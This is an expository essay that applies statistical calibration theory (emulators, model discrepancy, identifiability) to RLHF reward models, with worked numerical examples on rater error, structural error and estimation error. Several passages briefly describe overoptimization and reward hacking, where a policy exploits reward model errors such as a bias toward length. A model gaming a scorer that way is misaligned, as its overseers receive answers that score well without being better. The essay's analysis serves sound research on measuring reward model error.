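# Reward Models as Emulators: Separating Estimation Error from Systematic Discrepancy with Human Judgment

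## Reward models, emulators and the discrepancy term

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's outputs in place of human judges, who are slow and expensive. Developers train it on human judgments, usually choices between two answers to the same prompt, and then use its scores to train or evaluate another model. The scores never match human judgment exactly. Some of the mismatch comes from having too few judgments to learn from. The rest would remain even with a million more, because the reward model cannot represent the pattern in people's choices or because the people chose in a hurry.

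Statisticians who study computer simulations deal with two similar errors. A climate model can take days to run, so they fit a faster approximation to a limited number of runs, and that approximation is uncertain for inputs they haven't run. The climate model also differs from the real climate. More runs reduce the first error but not the second. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) has an equation with a separate term for each error. Whether that equation can also describe the gap between a reward model and human judgment depends on which term the reward model corresponds to, and there are two defensible answers.

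### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without a written formula for the goal. Having a person score everything an agent did would have taken hundreds or thousands of hours. Contractors instead watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

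Language-model developers follow the same plan. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the standard version, used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and human raters label each pair by picking one answer. The reward model starts as a copy of the same language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y.

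The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons, connects the choices to the numbers. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference of their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average, where y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l the one the rater passed over:

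loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training adjusts the weights to correct the ranking.

This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons fix the scores only up to a constant per prompt. Christiano and colleagues call the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and normalize them to have mean zero. A score of 1.7 therefore has meaning only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt, and the same is true of any claim that a reward model scores an answer too high.

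"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also allows for rater mistakes. It assumes a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps every predicted preference between 5% and 95%. The paper's reason is that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one option is plainly better, whereas under the Bradley–Terry formula alone, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in reward grows.

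Developers then use the finished reward model in one of two ways, both of which *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes as popular. One is to sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N, or rejection sampling). The other is reinforcement learning, commonly with an algorithm called PPO, which changes the weights of the policy, the model in training, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward in that case usually carries a penalty:

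r(x, y) − β [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the model it started from, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps π close to π_ref. Adding the same constant to every answer's score for a given prompt doesn't affect either method. Errors that vary between answers do affect them, because both methods favor high scores and so tend to produce answers that the reward model overrates. With enough optimization, this leads to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls.

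Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), describes preference data for reward models as still in extensive use. Where a task has a checkable answer, such as a maths problem or code with tests, developers can use the check as the reward. In his 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says they use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) teaches the same sequence of fine-tuning, reward model and PPO, and adds that developers can repeat it, collecting new comparisons on the updated model's answers. It is harder to establish what the leading labs do in detail because, as Lambert complains, industrial practice is closed.

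AI judges do a similar job to reward models, but they are general language models that developers prompt to grade answers, with no special training on comparisons. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes them as widely used to evaluate chatbots and agents. A person needs minutes to grade each item, while a judge call takes seconds and costs cents, and one product release can trigger thousands of calls. The judge's score often differs from the human's by half a point or more on a five-point scale. In the study of errors, an AI judge plays the same role as a reward model, because both are cheaper substitutes for costly human scoring.

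### Simulators and emulators

*Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (O'Hagan, 2004) uses "simulator" to mean a computer program that represents a real system, taking inputs x and returning an output f(x). Learning how the output responds to each input can take millions of runs. Even at one second per run, a million runs take 11.5 days, and many simulators take hours per run.

An emulator is a statistical approximation of a simulator, fitted to a modest number of runs. O'Hagan says it should return the known output with no uncertainty at inputs where the simulator has already run, and give a plausible guess with a realistic spread everywhere else. This spread distinguishes an emulator from an ordinary curve fit.

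The usual choice is a Gaussian process. It treats the outputs at any set of inputs as jointly normal, with a covariance k that falls off as two inputs get further apart. After some runs with outputs **y**, the prediction at a new input x* has a mean and a variance, which Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, give as:

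mean = m(x*) + k*ᵀ K⁻¹ (**y** − **m**)

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ K⁻¹ k*

K holds the covariances among the runs, k* holds those between the runs and the new input, and m is the guess before any runs. For example, suppose that guess is 0 with variance 4, and a single run returns 2. At a new input whose correlation with the run is 0.5, the emulator predicts 1 with variance 3. At a closer input, with correlation 0.9, it predicts 1.8 with variance 0.76. At the run's own input, it predicts 2 with variance 0.

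The outputs **y** appear in the first formula but not the second. Once the modeller has chosen the covariance function, the stated uncertainty depends only on where the runs are. It measures distance from the data and uses no measurements of the real system. O'Hagan calls this uncertainty about what the program would return "code uncertainty", and it becomes negligible with enough runs.

By this definition, most reward models are not emulators, because they return a single score with no spread. O'Hagan also remarks that neural networks usually fail his second requirement because they allow too little uncertainty between training points. Twenty-two years later, Collins and colleagues still leave neural networks out of their review because the networks' uncertainty estimates are often less reliable than those of the older methods. A reward model becomes an emulator only when someone adds a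 believable spread to its scores, for instance by training several models and measuring how much they disagree.

### Why Kennedy and O'Hagan added a term

An emulator, however good, approximates a simulator. Kennedy and O'Hagan were concerned with the next step, from the simulator to the world. Their equation, in its common form, is:

observation = simulator(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

or z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε. The x are conditions that the experimenter knows, and θ are parameters that someone has to set by comparing the simulator with observations, which the field calls calibration. (Machine learning uses the same word for something else, matching stated probabilities to observed frequencies.)

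The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* describes an experiment in which two researchers dropped wiffle balls, light plastic balls full of holes, from 21 heights, three times each, and timed the 63 falls. Here x is the height, the simulator is a formula for falling bodies, and θ holds the strength of gravity and the drag on the ball. The formula leaves out the ball's spin and any movement of the air, so even with the best θ it may be off by an amount, δ, that can change with height. The noise ε accounts for the differences among drops from the same height, and repeating the drops makes it possible to estimate ε separately from the other terms.

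A formula for a falling ball takes almost no computation to evaluate. When a simulator is slow, an emulator replaces it in the equation and adds its own uncertainty. Sung and Tuo, in *A review on computer model calibration*, treat the fast and slow cases separately for this reason. They also note that Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 paper multiplied the simulator by an unknown factor ρ, which most later work sets to 1. Kennedy and O'Hagan modeled the discrepancy with a second Gaussian process so that they could infer its shape from the data.

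Kennedy and O'Hagan report that before their work, people typically fitted θ by ad hoc methods and then predicted with the fitted values. They wanted predictions that accounted for all the uncertainty, including what remained about θ after fitting, and that corrected for errors visible "from even the best-fitting parameter values". They tried the method on data from a radiation release at Tomsk. In his later slides, *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O'Hagan (2015) gives two reasons for adding the discrepancy term. It represents an uncertainty that was already present, and it makes over-fitting θ less likely.

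Over-fitting occurs because, without δ in the equation, everything the simulator gets wrong has to go into θ or the noise. The fit then adjusts the parameters to absorb errors unrelated to them. *Why Model Discrepancy?*, a documentation page for the emulation package mogp-emulator, adds that a modeller who ignores discrepancy may also reject a useful model because it misses the data by more than the measurement error, even though no model of that kind could have done better.

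Researchers in the field have treated the two kinds of error separately ever since. A report from the National Academies Press lists "limited evaluations of the computational model" and model discrepancy as separate sources of uncertainty, and notes that a simulator fast enough to run at any input would remove the first. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) still calls the 2001 framework particularly influential. A well-known weakness of the framework is that different pairs of θ and δ can fit the same observations equally well, so the data alone cannot determine how much of the misfit is due to θ and how much to δ.

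### Two ways to map the equation onto reward models

In the strict mapping, the human raters are the simulator because, like the simulator in a computer experiment, they are expensive and can be used only a limited number of times. They take a prompt and two answers and return a choice. The reward model is their emulator. Reality is considered judgment, which is what people would judge with enough time, information and reflection.

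In the looser mapping, the simulator is the reward model family, which is the set of scoring functions the network can compute as its weights vary. The weights are θ, training is calibration, and reality is the raters' choices. No emulator is needed, because a reward model takes little compute to run. This matches the wiffle-ball case, which has a formula that takes almost no compute and some real measurements.

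| In the equation | Raters as simulator | Reward model family as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | considered judgment | rater judgment |
| Simulator | the raters and their procedure | all scorers the network can represent |
| Parameters θ | instructions, interface, time allowed | the network's weights |
| Emulator | the trained reward model | none needed |
| Observations of reality | careful, trusted judgments | ordinary labels |

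Neither mapping fits every case. The entry for θ in the first column fits loosely, because nobody tunes labelling instructions the way a modeller tunes a drag coefficient. The instructions do change the output, though. Lambert points out that even the number of points on the rating scale, and whether raters may declare a tie, alter the data. A bigger problem is that the strict mapping needs observations of considered judgment, which most labelling projects don't collect. Kennedy and O'Hagan had field measurements from Tomsk, whereas a team with a hundred thousand quick comparisons has many simulator runs but no field data.

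The strict mapping also leaves out an error. A Gaussian process converges on the simulator as runs are added, but a reward model may not converge on its raters, because it must give each answer one number and because its network may be unable to represent what they respond to. A similar error arises in computer experiments. When a simulator returns a long vector, such as a temperature map, modellers often compress it to a few main patterns and emulate only those. Collins and colleagues note that better emulation of the retained patterns cannot remove the error from the discarded ones, and they include that error as a separate term.

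The looser mapping captures that error well but misses the other one, because it treats rater judgment as reality and so doesn't allow for raters being wrong. Lambert lists reasons to expect that they sometimes are, or at least that their choices are not stable enough to be treated as definitive: preferences drift during and after labelling, and they depend on context and framing.

### One decomposition

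Each mapping leaves out something the other has, so it is better to keep both. Write G for considered judgment and H for rater judgment, the average judgment that the actual labelling procedure would yield with unlimited labels. Write r̂ for the trained reward model and r* for the best that its model class could reach with unlimited labels. Then:

G − r̂ = (G − H) + (H − r*) + (r* − r̂)

This holds because H and r* cancel, and it is useful because the brackets have different remedies. G − H is the rater discrepancy, which comes from the strict mapping. H − r* is the structural discrepancy, which comes from the looser mapping and which climate scientists would call structural error. The last bracket, r* − r̂, is estimation error, which researchers try to measure with an ensemble's spread. Checking a reward model against actual labels also introduces label noise, because a single label is one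 person's choice on one occasion and not the average H.

G, H, r* and r̂ must be on one scale, and the free constant must be removed. Both can be done by choosing a reference answer for the prompt and expressing each quantity as the log-odds of preferring another answer to the reference. The reference then scores zero on all four.

In an invented example, someone asks whether a herbal supplement will stop their migraines. The reference answer is a short statement that the evidence is weak. The other answer is long, warm and more confident than the evidence justifies.

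- With unlimited labels, 73% of raters would pick the long answer, so H = 1.0.
- Given time to look up the studies, only 38% of people would, so G = −0.5.
- The best reward model in the class cannot quite tell length from detail and gives r* = 1.4.
- The model that the developers actually trained gives r̂ = 1.7.

The total gap on this answer is −0.5 − 1.7 = −2.2. Most of it is a rater discrepancy of −1.5, caused by the raters' haste. The rest is a structural discrepancy of −0.4 and an estimation error of −0.3.

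In simple cases estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so if the developers bought a hundred times as many labels of the same kind, it would typically fall from 0.3 to 0.03. The gap between the reward model's score and considered judgment would fall from 2.2 to about 1.93, and even more labels would not bring it much below 1.9. If the score came with an accurate estimate of its estimation error, it would change from 1.7 ± 0.3 to 1.43 ± 0.03. The stated uncertainty would fall by nine tenths, but the gap would fall by only about an eighth. More labels can also widen the gap. If the first model had erred low, with r̂ = 0.9, its gap would have been only 1.4, and the extra labels would have widened it to about 1.9 by removing an error that cancelled part of the others.

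*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) contains a similar theorem. It bounds the error in a linear reward learned from an imperfect estimate of the state of the world. One part of the bound falls as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of comparisons. A second part comes from error in the state estimate, and a third from regularization, a standard penalty that keeps the weights small. If the state error and the regularization are held fixed, neither of these parts depends on N. In the paper's simulations, more comparisons improved the reward estimate but did not remove the effect of the state error. The setting is much simpler than a language model, and the labels came from an exact Bradley–Terry formula, so the results don't cover raters who are themselves mistaken.

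Label noise is like the scatter in the ball drops. If a hundred raters compare the two migraine answers, the share who choose the long one has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or 0.23 in log-odds. That is precise enough to show that the reward model's 1.7 is too high compared with the raters' 1.0. But the raters' choices alone can't be used to separate the 0.7 difference into its structural and estimation parts. They also provide no information about the −1.5, however many raters take part, because estimating it requires a different kind of judgment.

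"The best its model class could reach", r*, can depend on which answers people compared as well as on the network. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of Bradley–Terry scores can match people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores change with the mix of answers compared. "More labels of the same kind" therefore has to mean more labels on the same mix of answers.

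### Parts of the framework already in use

No published work seems to have applied the full Kennedy–O'Hagan framework to reward models by name. Several papers contain parts of it.

Existing work covers emulator uncertainty best. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the weights of the reward model's last layer as random, which gives each score a spread, and models the ambiguity of human choices separately. This provides two of the needed terms, estimation error and label noise. Neither term represents a lasting difference between the model class and the raters, or between the raters and considered judgment.

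*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward into a true component and a spurious one, something that the preference data reward but that does not make an answer acceptable in use. The spurious component is close to the rater discrepancy. However, the paper introduces the split by observing that developers estimate rewards from finite data, and so conflates estimation error with discrepancy. If the preference data themselves reward a feature, collecting more labels would not remove it, so the finite sample is not its cause.

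Work on AI judges has gone further with discrepancy, because researchers there usually have human and machine scores for the same items. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* treats the judge as biased and learns a correction from a modest set of paired ratings. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the same idea for language models that simulate survey respondents, with a "rectifier" estimated from people's and the model's answers to the same questions. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) bounds the mismatch between a weak judge and a costlier check, and uses the bound to decide when the costlier check is worth running.

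*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) is probably the most closely related work. It models the difference between human and LLM judgments as an explicit term that depends on measured features of the answers, and it tests statistically which features matter. In emulator terms, this is a discrepancy term δ(x) with a chosen form. However, the human labels can only correct the judge's differences from the people who supplied them. If those people preferred the confident migraine answer, the correction moves the judge towards preferring it too.

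## A machine with friction: what happens when a wrong model is fitted

*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) shows which errors adding a discrepancy term to a model corrects and which remain. Its example is an imaginary machine simple enough to check by hand.

The machine turns effort, x, into work, y. Without friction it would deliver y = βx, where β, the rate at which effort becomes work, is 0.65. Friction takes a share that grows with effort, so the machine really delivers

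ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 1, the machine delivers 0.62 instead of the ideal 0.65. At an effort of 4, it delivers 2.17 instead of 2.60, a loss of about 17%. The modeller leaves out the friction and fits the straight line y = βx to noisy measurements.

β still has a correct value, which is the slope of the true curve at x = 0, where the losses disappear. O'Hagan calls such a quantity a physical parameter. He contrasts it with a tuning parameter, which modellers adjust only to improve the fit and whose "true" value doesn't interest them.

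### More data and a wrong slope

In his slides on the machine, O'Hagan fits the line by ordinary regression to 11, 31 or 91 measurements, spread evenly over one of three ranges of effort. These are the slopes he gets, with their standard deviations in brackets:

| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
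| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With unlimited data, the estimated uncertainty is zero, yet all three slopes are wrong. They differ because the ratio of work to effort falls steadily, from 0.65 near zero effort to 0.50 at an effort of 6, while the fitted line has a constant ratio. Regression therefore gives an intermediate slope that depends on where the measurements are.

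Extra measurements make the modeller more confident without making the estimated slope more accurate. For efforts between 2 and 6, the estimate barely changes as the sample grows from 11 to 91, but its distance from the true value grows from 5 standard deviations to 17. The estimate of 0.656 is the only one close to the true value, and that is by luck. With more data over the same range, the estimate drops back towards 0.605.

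The modeller might not notice that the model is wrong. The standard deviations in the table imply measurement noise of about 0.25, while the best line for efforts of 0.1 to 4 is never more than 0.1 from the true curve. The review *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors left after fitting form a smooth pattern. They do here, because the line is too low at small efforts and too high at large ones, but by a rough calculation it would take a couple of hundred measurements to see that pattern through the noise.

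O'Hagan's other example is an object in a hot medium, which warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The model for its temperature is θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), and the true temperature is 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5). With 91 measurements from the early warming phase, between times 0.1 and 1, the fitted model peaks at 19.4 at time 5.0. The real peak is 12.2, at time 2.2. Measurements between times 0.4 and 4 include the peak and locate it fairly well, at 11.9 and time 2.5, but the estimate of the initial heating rate moves further from its true value of 10, from 10.6 to 12.8. Fitting adjusts the parameters to compensate for the formula's errors over the range measured, so data from another range give different wrong parameters.

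### What the discrepancy term repairs

The Kennedy–O'Hagan version of the machine is z = βx + δ(x) + ε. The discrepancy δ has a Gaussian process prior with mean zero, so before seeing any data the modeller considers errors in either direction equally likely.

Prediction within the range of the data improves greatly. With measurements at efforts up to 4, O'Hagan's prediction of the work at an effort of 1.5 gets better as data accumulate. The sum βx + δ(x) is flexible enough to follow the true curve wherever there are measurements, even though the modeller has not included friction in the formula.

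The slope's distribution is now much wider and no longer narrows around a wrong value, but the estimate is still below the true value of 0.65. In *Physical Parameter Calibration*, Li and Xiong (2022) report that the Kennedy–O'Hagan model, with no further assumptions about δ, gives an average slope of 0.535 with 31 measurements and 0.533 with 61. Plain least squares over the same range of effort gives 0.566, which is closer to the true value.

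The prior on δ explains this. If β is 0.65, δ has to reach −0.43 at an effort of 4, whereas if β is 0.535, δ never has to exceed 0.11 in the data. A zero-mean Gaussian process treats small, smooth discrepancies as more probable than large ones, so it favours the wrong slope of 0.535. That slope also makes δ positive over the whole range, which would mean that friction adds work.

Prediction outside the range of the data is a separate problem. O'Hagan finds the prediction at an effort of 6 acceptable, but more data don't improve it, because all the data lie between 0 and 4. Predictions get worse at larger efforts because, in the emulator formula from the previous section, the correlation between a new point and the measurements fades with distance. The predicted δ then returns to its prior mean of zero, leaving only the straight line. With a slope of 0.535, the line gives 3.2 at an effort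 of 6, where the machine delivers 3.0, and 10.7 at an effort of 20, where the machine delivers 6.5. The stated uncertainty grows with distance, but O'Hagan warns that it may still be too small.

### Why the data cannot settle the slope

Marmin and Filippone (2018) recount in *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* that discussants of Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 paper had already raised the difficulty. The proof takes two lines. Let ζ be the true process and η the simulator, and pick any θ.

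Define δ(x) = ζ(x) − η(x, θ).

Then η(x, θ) + δ(x) = ζ(x) for every x.

So every θ fits reality perfectly with the right δ. At an effort of 2, the machine delivers 1.18. That is 1.30 − 0.12 if β is 0.65, 1.00 + 0.18 if β is 0.5, and 4.00 − 2.82 if β is 2, even though a machine with that β would create energy. Measurements at other efforts don't help, because δ can take whatever value makes the sum match there too. With unlimited data, we could determine the sum exactly within the measured range, but not how much of it comes from the model and how much from δ.

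A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine its value. In the Kennedy–O'Hagan model, β is not identifiable because different pairs of β and δ fit the data equally well. A Bayesian analysis still gives a distribution for β, but only the priors make one of these pairs more probable than another. The 0.533 above results mostly from what the modeller assumed about δ.

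### Supplying the shape of the friction

The proof covers every method that relies on the data alone, so any remedy has to add an assumption. Li and Xiong compare several assumptions on the machine, using 61 simulated measurements at efforts between 0.2 and 4. The least-squares figure is the exact value that unlimited data would give.

| Assumption | Estimated β (true value 0.65) |
|---|---|
| Zero-mean Gaussian process discrepancy | 0.533 |
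| β is the least-squares best fit | 0.566 |
| Discrepancy averages zero over efforts 0.2 to 4 | 0.574 |
| Discrepancy averages zero over efforts 0.2 to 1 | 0.629 |
| Gaussian process with constraints on its shape | 0.638 |
| Modeller supplies the true average loss | 0.650 |

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's own remedy is to constrain the shape of δ. They require δ(0) = 0 because a machine loses nothing when no effort goes in, and δ′(0) = 0 because losses are negligible at very small efforts. They also require δ to slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, because losses to friction grow with effort.

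The condition δ′(0) = 0 probably helps most in estimating β. Differentiating ζ(x) = βx + δ(x) at zero gives ζ′(0) = β + δ′(0), so if δ′(0) is zero, β must equal the slope of the real curve at the origin. Measurements at small efforts provide a lot of information about that slope, so they can nearly determine β, which no data could do without the condition.

Li and Xiong object that such conditions on derivatives are strong and hard to obtain, and they propose using a weaker kind of knowledge. Their method splits the total mismatch into an intrinsic part, which remains at the true θ, and a part due to using the wrong θ. The modeller then fixes the average of the intrinsic part over some region. Setting that average to zero over the whole range gives a slope of 0.574. If the modeller knows only that the formula works better at small efforts, and sets the average to zero just there, the slope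 improves to 0.629.

In the last row, Li and Xiong reach 0.650 by supplying the correct average loss, about 0.16, which they computed from the true formula. The data alone give 0.574, and the rest comes from the assumed loss. If they had assumed half that loss, the answer would have been about 0.61.

Knowing the shape of δ between 0 and 4 doesn't give its shape at 20. O'Hagan says extrapolation also requires good prior knowledge of the discrepancy outside the range of the data, which he calls "seriously challenging". The constraints he lists extend only to an effort of 1.5.

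### Changing the question to the best fit

Another response is to give up on the true slope and define θ as something the data can determine. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, define it as the value that brings the simulator closest to reality on average:

θ* = the θ that minimizes ∫ [ζ(x) − η(x, θ)]² dx

They call this the L₂ projection. The true process ζ is identifiable within the range of the data, so θ* is also identifiable if the minimum is unique. For the machine, θ* is the least-squares slope.

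Tuo and Wu also proved that, as the data become dense, the estimate from a simplified Kennedy–O'Hagan method converges instead to the θ whose discrepancy is smallest by a measure that penalizes rapid oscillation as well as size. To show that this can matter, they compared three computer codes. Two had smooth errors, each with an overall size of about 4.5. The third had the error sin 2πx, with an overall size of 1, and was more accurate than the others at every point. The Kennedy–O'Hagan criterion, evaluated at 11 points, gave penalties of 12.6 and 57.9 to the smooth errors and 17,979 to the sine wave. It therefore selected a code whose overall error was more than four times that of the most accurate code. Estimating the correlation length from the data did not change the selection, although a short enough correlation length ranked the codes correctly.

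This is probably also why the Gaussian process led to 0.533 for the machine rather than 0.566. At 0.533 the discrepancy has the same sign throughout the data, while at 0.566 it changes from positive to negative, which is less probable under a prior that favours smooth functions.

Tuo and Wu's definition has had practical successes. In *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models* (2015), both the L₂ method and ordinary least squares outperform Kennedy–O'Hagan calibration, and the L₂ estimates vary less than the least-squares estimates. But the paper defines the purpose of calibration as finding θ*, so the comparison favours methods built to find it. *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) adds a full account of the uncertainty in θ. It places a Gaussian process prior on the real process. Each possible real curve has its own best-fitting θ, so a distribution over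 curves gives a distribution over θ.

Plumlee's 2017 method arrives at nearly the same place from inside the Kennedy–O'Hagan framework. It makes the discrepancy orthogonal to the simulator's gradient, the change in its output for a small change in θ, so that δ cannot imitate an adjustment of the parameters. For the machine, the gradient of βx with respect to β is just x, and the condition is ∫ x δ(x) dx = 0. Substituting δ(x) = ζ(x) − βx gives

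β = ∫ x ζ(x) dx / ∫ x² dx

which is the least-squares formula again. Orthogonality therefore makes β identifiable at 0.566, not at 0.65.

*Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (Kuppa, Panesi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to corrections placed inside the simulator, at the step where its designers made an approximation. In the machine, that would mean letting the conversion rate β vary with effort instead of adding δ to the work. Kuppa, Panesi and colleagues value the method because the fitted simulator still makes sensible predictions without its correction. In their examples, the corrected models follow the trends in the data, and the estimates of the parameters and of the correction are almost uncorrelated. Outside the range of the data, the predictions return to the modeller's prior assumptions.

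The best-fit definition assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Tuo and Wu justify it by the expected squared error at a new point drawn evenly from the same range. A slope of 0.566 is a good choice for someone who will run the machine at efforts between 0.2 and 4, but it is wrong as an estimate of the machine's efficiency without friction. Errors of this kind can be large. In Li and Xiong's example of a falling ball, the formula leaves out air resistance, and the best-fitting strength of gravity is 7.41 when the true value is 10.

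### Emulators, extra outputs and intermediate variables

When the simulator is slow, modellers use an emulator in its place. If they fit everything at once, field measurements can distort the emulator so that it absorbs the simulator's errors. To prevent this, modellers often fit the emulator to simulator runs alone and hold it fixed while estimating the rest. Tucker, Collins and colleagues (2026) do this in *Elastic Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Model Calibration*, citing earlier work in which it made estimates of θ more robust. The approach assumes that there are enough runs to determine the emulator without the field data.

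This does not reduce the ambiguity between θ and δ. The slope in the machine's formula is unidentifiable even though the formula needs no emulator. Tucker and colleagues themselves say that the modeller must constrain either the parameters or the discrepancy well in advance, preferably the parameters.

Measuring more than one output can help more. Suppose friction turns all the lost work into heat, and someone measures the heat too. Work plus heat is then 0.65x at every effort, so a straight line through the sum gives the right slope. The heat measurements help because the modeller knows how the error in one output relates to the other. If each output had its own unrestricted δ, the two-line proof would apply to both, and β would be as uncertain as before.

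van Beek, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration*, study this more generally. In their numerical experiments, extra outputs constrained the parameters in complementary ways. Allowing each output its own level of measurement noise had a different effect. It made the method less overconfident, but it didn't necessarily bring the estimates closer to the true parameters. They also calibrated a model of a lithium-ion battery, where their analysis separated parameters that the data constrained strongly from those they constrained weakly. Such a diagnosis is valuable even when it improves no estimate, because it tells the modeller which parameters not to trust. It still depends on the assumed relations among the outputs.

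Yuchi, Grosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables*, make δ a function of a few of the many physically meaningful quantities that a simulator computes on the way to its output, instead of the original inputs. They work with simulations of atomic nuclei that predict binding energy, the energy needed to take a nucleus apart. The simulator solves an approximate equation, so no parameter setting can reduce its error below some unknown level. They keep only intermediate variables that reduce the prediction error when used alone, and they limit the overall size of δ so that it doesn't absorb variation that the simulator could explain. The method predicted binding energies better than their baseline.

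They also fit the emulator and the discrepancy together, and criticise the usual practice of fitting δ afterwards to the remaining error, which they say risks bias and loses part of the uncertainty. Tucker and colleagues' precaution is compatible with this criticism as long as they estimate θ and δ jointly once the emulator is fixed.

Intermediate variables could in principle help with extrapolation. A nucleus unlike any in the data may still produce intermediate quantities within the range the data cover, and Yuchi and colleagues cite earlier nuclear models of this type that extrapolated well. Extrapolating this way requires the simulator's error to depend on those quantities in the same way for new nuclei as for old ones. Yuchi and colleagues expect predictions to get worse when the quantities themselves fall outside that range, and they chose their variables partly to avoid this.

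### What this means for a fitted scorer

A reward model's weights are tuning parameters. Nobody needs the true value of one weight among billions, and many settings of the weights produce almost the same scores, so failing to identify θ does little harm by itself. It does harm when someone treats part of the fitted model as a fact about people, for example by reading a coefficient on warmth as the value that raters place on warmth. If the model leaves out something that raters respond to, that coefficient can be wrong in the same way as the machine's slope, and more labels will narrow its error bars without correcting it.

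The quantity r* is the best fit that a reward model's class could reach with unlimited labels. Its definition is like Tuo and Wu's, but uses the Bradley–Terry loss instead of squared error. r* depends on the mix of answers compared, much as the machine's best slope depends on the range of effort. The structural discrepancy H − r* therefore also depends on the mix, and a measurement of it holds only for the mix used.

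Within that mix, a team can correct the scores without understanding why they are wrong. It needs enough human labels on answers similar to those the scorer will judge, and a correction flexible enough to fit the difference between the scores and the labels. This corresponds to predicting the machine's output at an effort of 1.5.

Training a policy against the scores is more like predicting at x = 20. Suppose that x is the length of an answer in hundreds of words, that rater judgment follows the machine's curve, and that the scorer is a straight line fitted to answers of up to 400 words. The line adds about 0.565 per hundred words. At 2,000 words the scorer gives 11.3, while rater judgment is 6.5. A zero-mean correction learned from the short answers would have shrunk to zero at that length, so the policy would still gain far too much from writing more.

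To fix this in advance, the team would have to know something it can't learn from the short answers, such as how quickly the benefit of extra length levels off. Otherwise it can collect comparisons of long answers, so that the reward model interpolates instead of extrapolating. Developers do this when they gather new labels on each updated model's answers. The policy then trains against the new scores and may again move beyond the labelled answers, in length or in some other respect, so labelling has to continue as long as training does.

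## Human preferences that a single score cannot reproduce

The slope of the line fitted to the machine with friction changed with the range of effort measured. A reward model's scores can similarly depend on its training data, as an example with just three answers shows.

Suppose raters compare a short answer A, a medium-length answer B and a long answer C to the same prompt. Seventy percent of the raters like brevity and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 30% like detail and rank them C, B, A. Every rater is consistent, and in each of the three pairs, 70% of the raters prefer the shorter answer.

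Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer A to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% preference means a score gap of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the developers collect only A–B and B–C comparisons, the two gaps add up to put A 1.69 above C, which predicts that 84% of people prefer A to C. If they collect only A–B and A–C comparisons, the gap between A and C is the correct 0.85, but B and C get equal scores. If they collect equal numbers of all three comparisons, the fitted gap is slightly wrong for every pair.

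| Preference | Raters | Fit to A–B and B–C | Fit to A–B and A–C | Fit to all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 64% |
| B over C | 70% | 70% | 50% | 64% |
| A over C | 70% | 84% | 70% | 76% |

No set of scores matches all three pairs, because the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The figures are for unlimited labels, so there is no estimation error and the whole mismatch is structural discrepancy. A larger network wouldn't help, since it would still give each answer one number.

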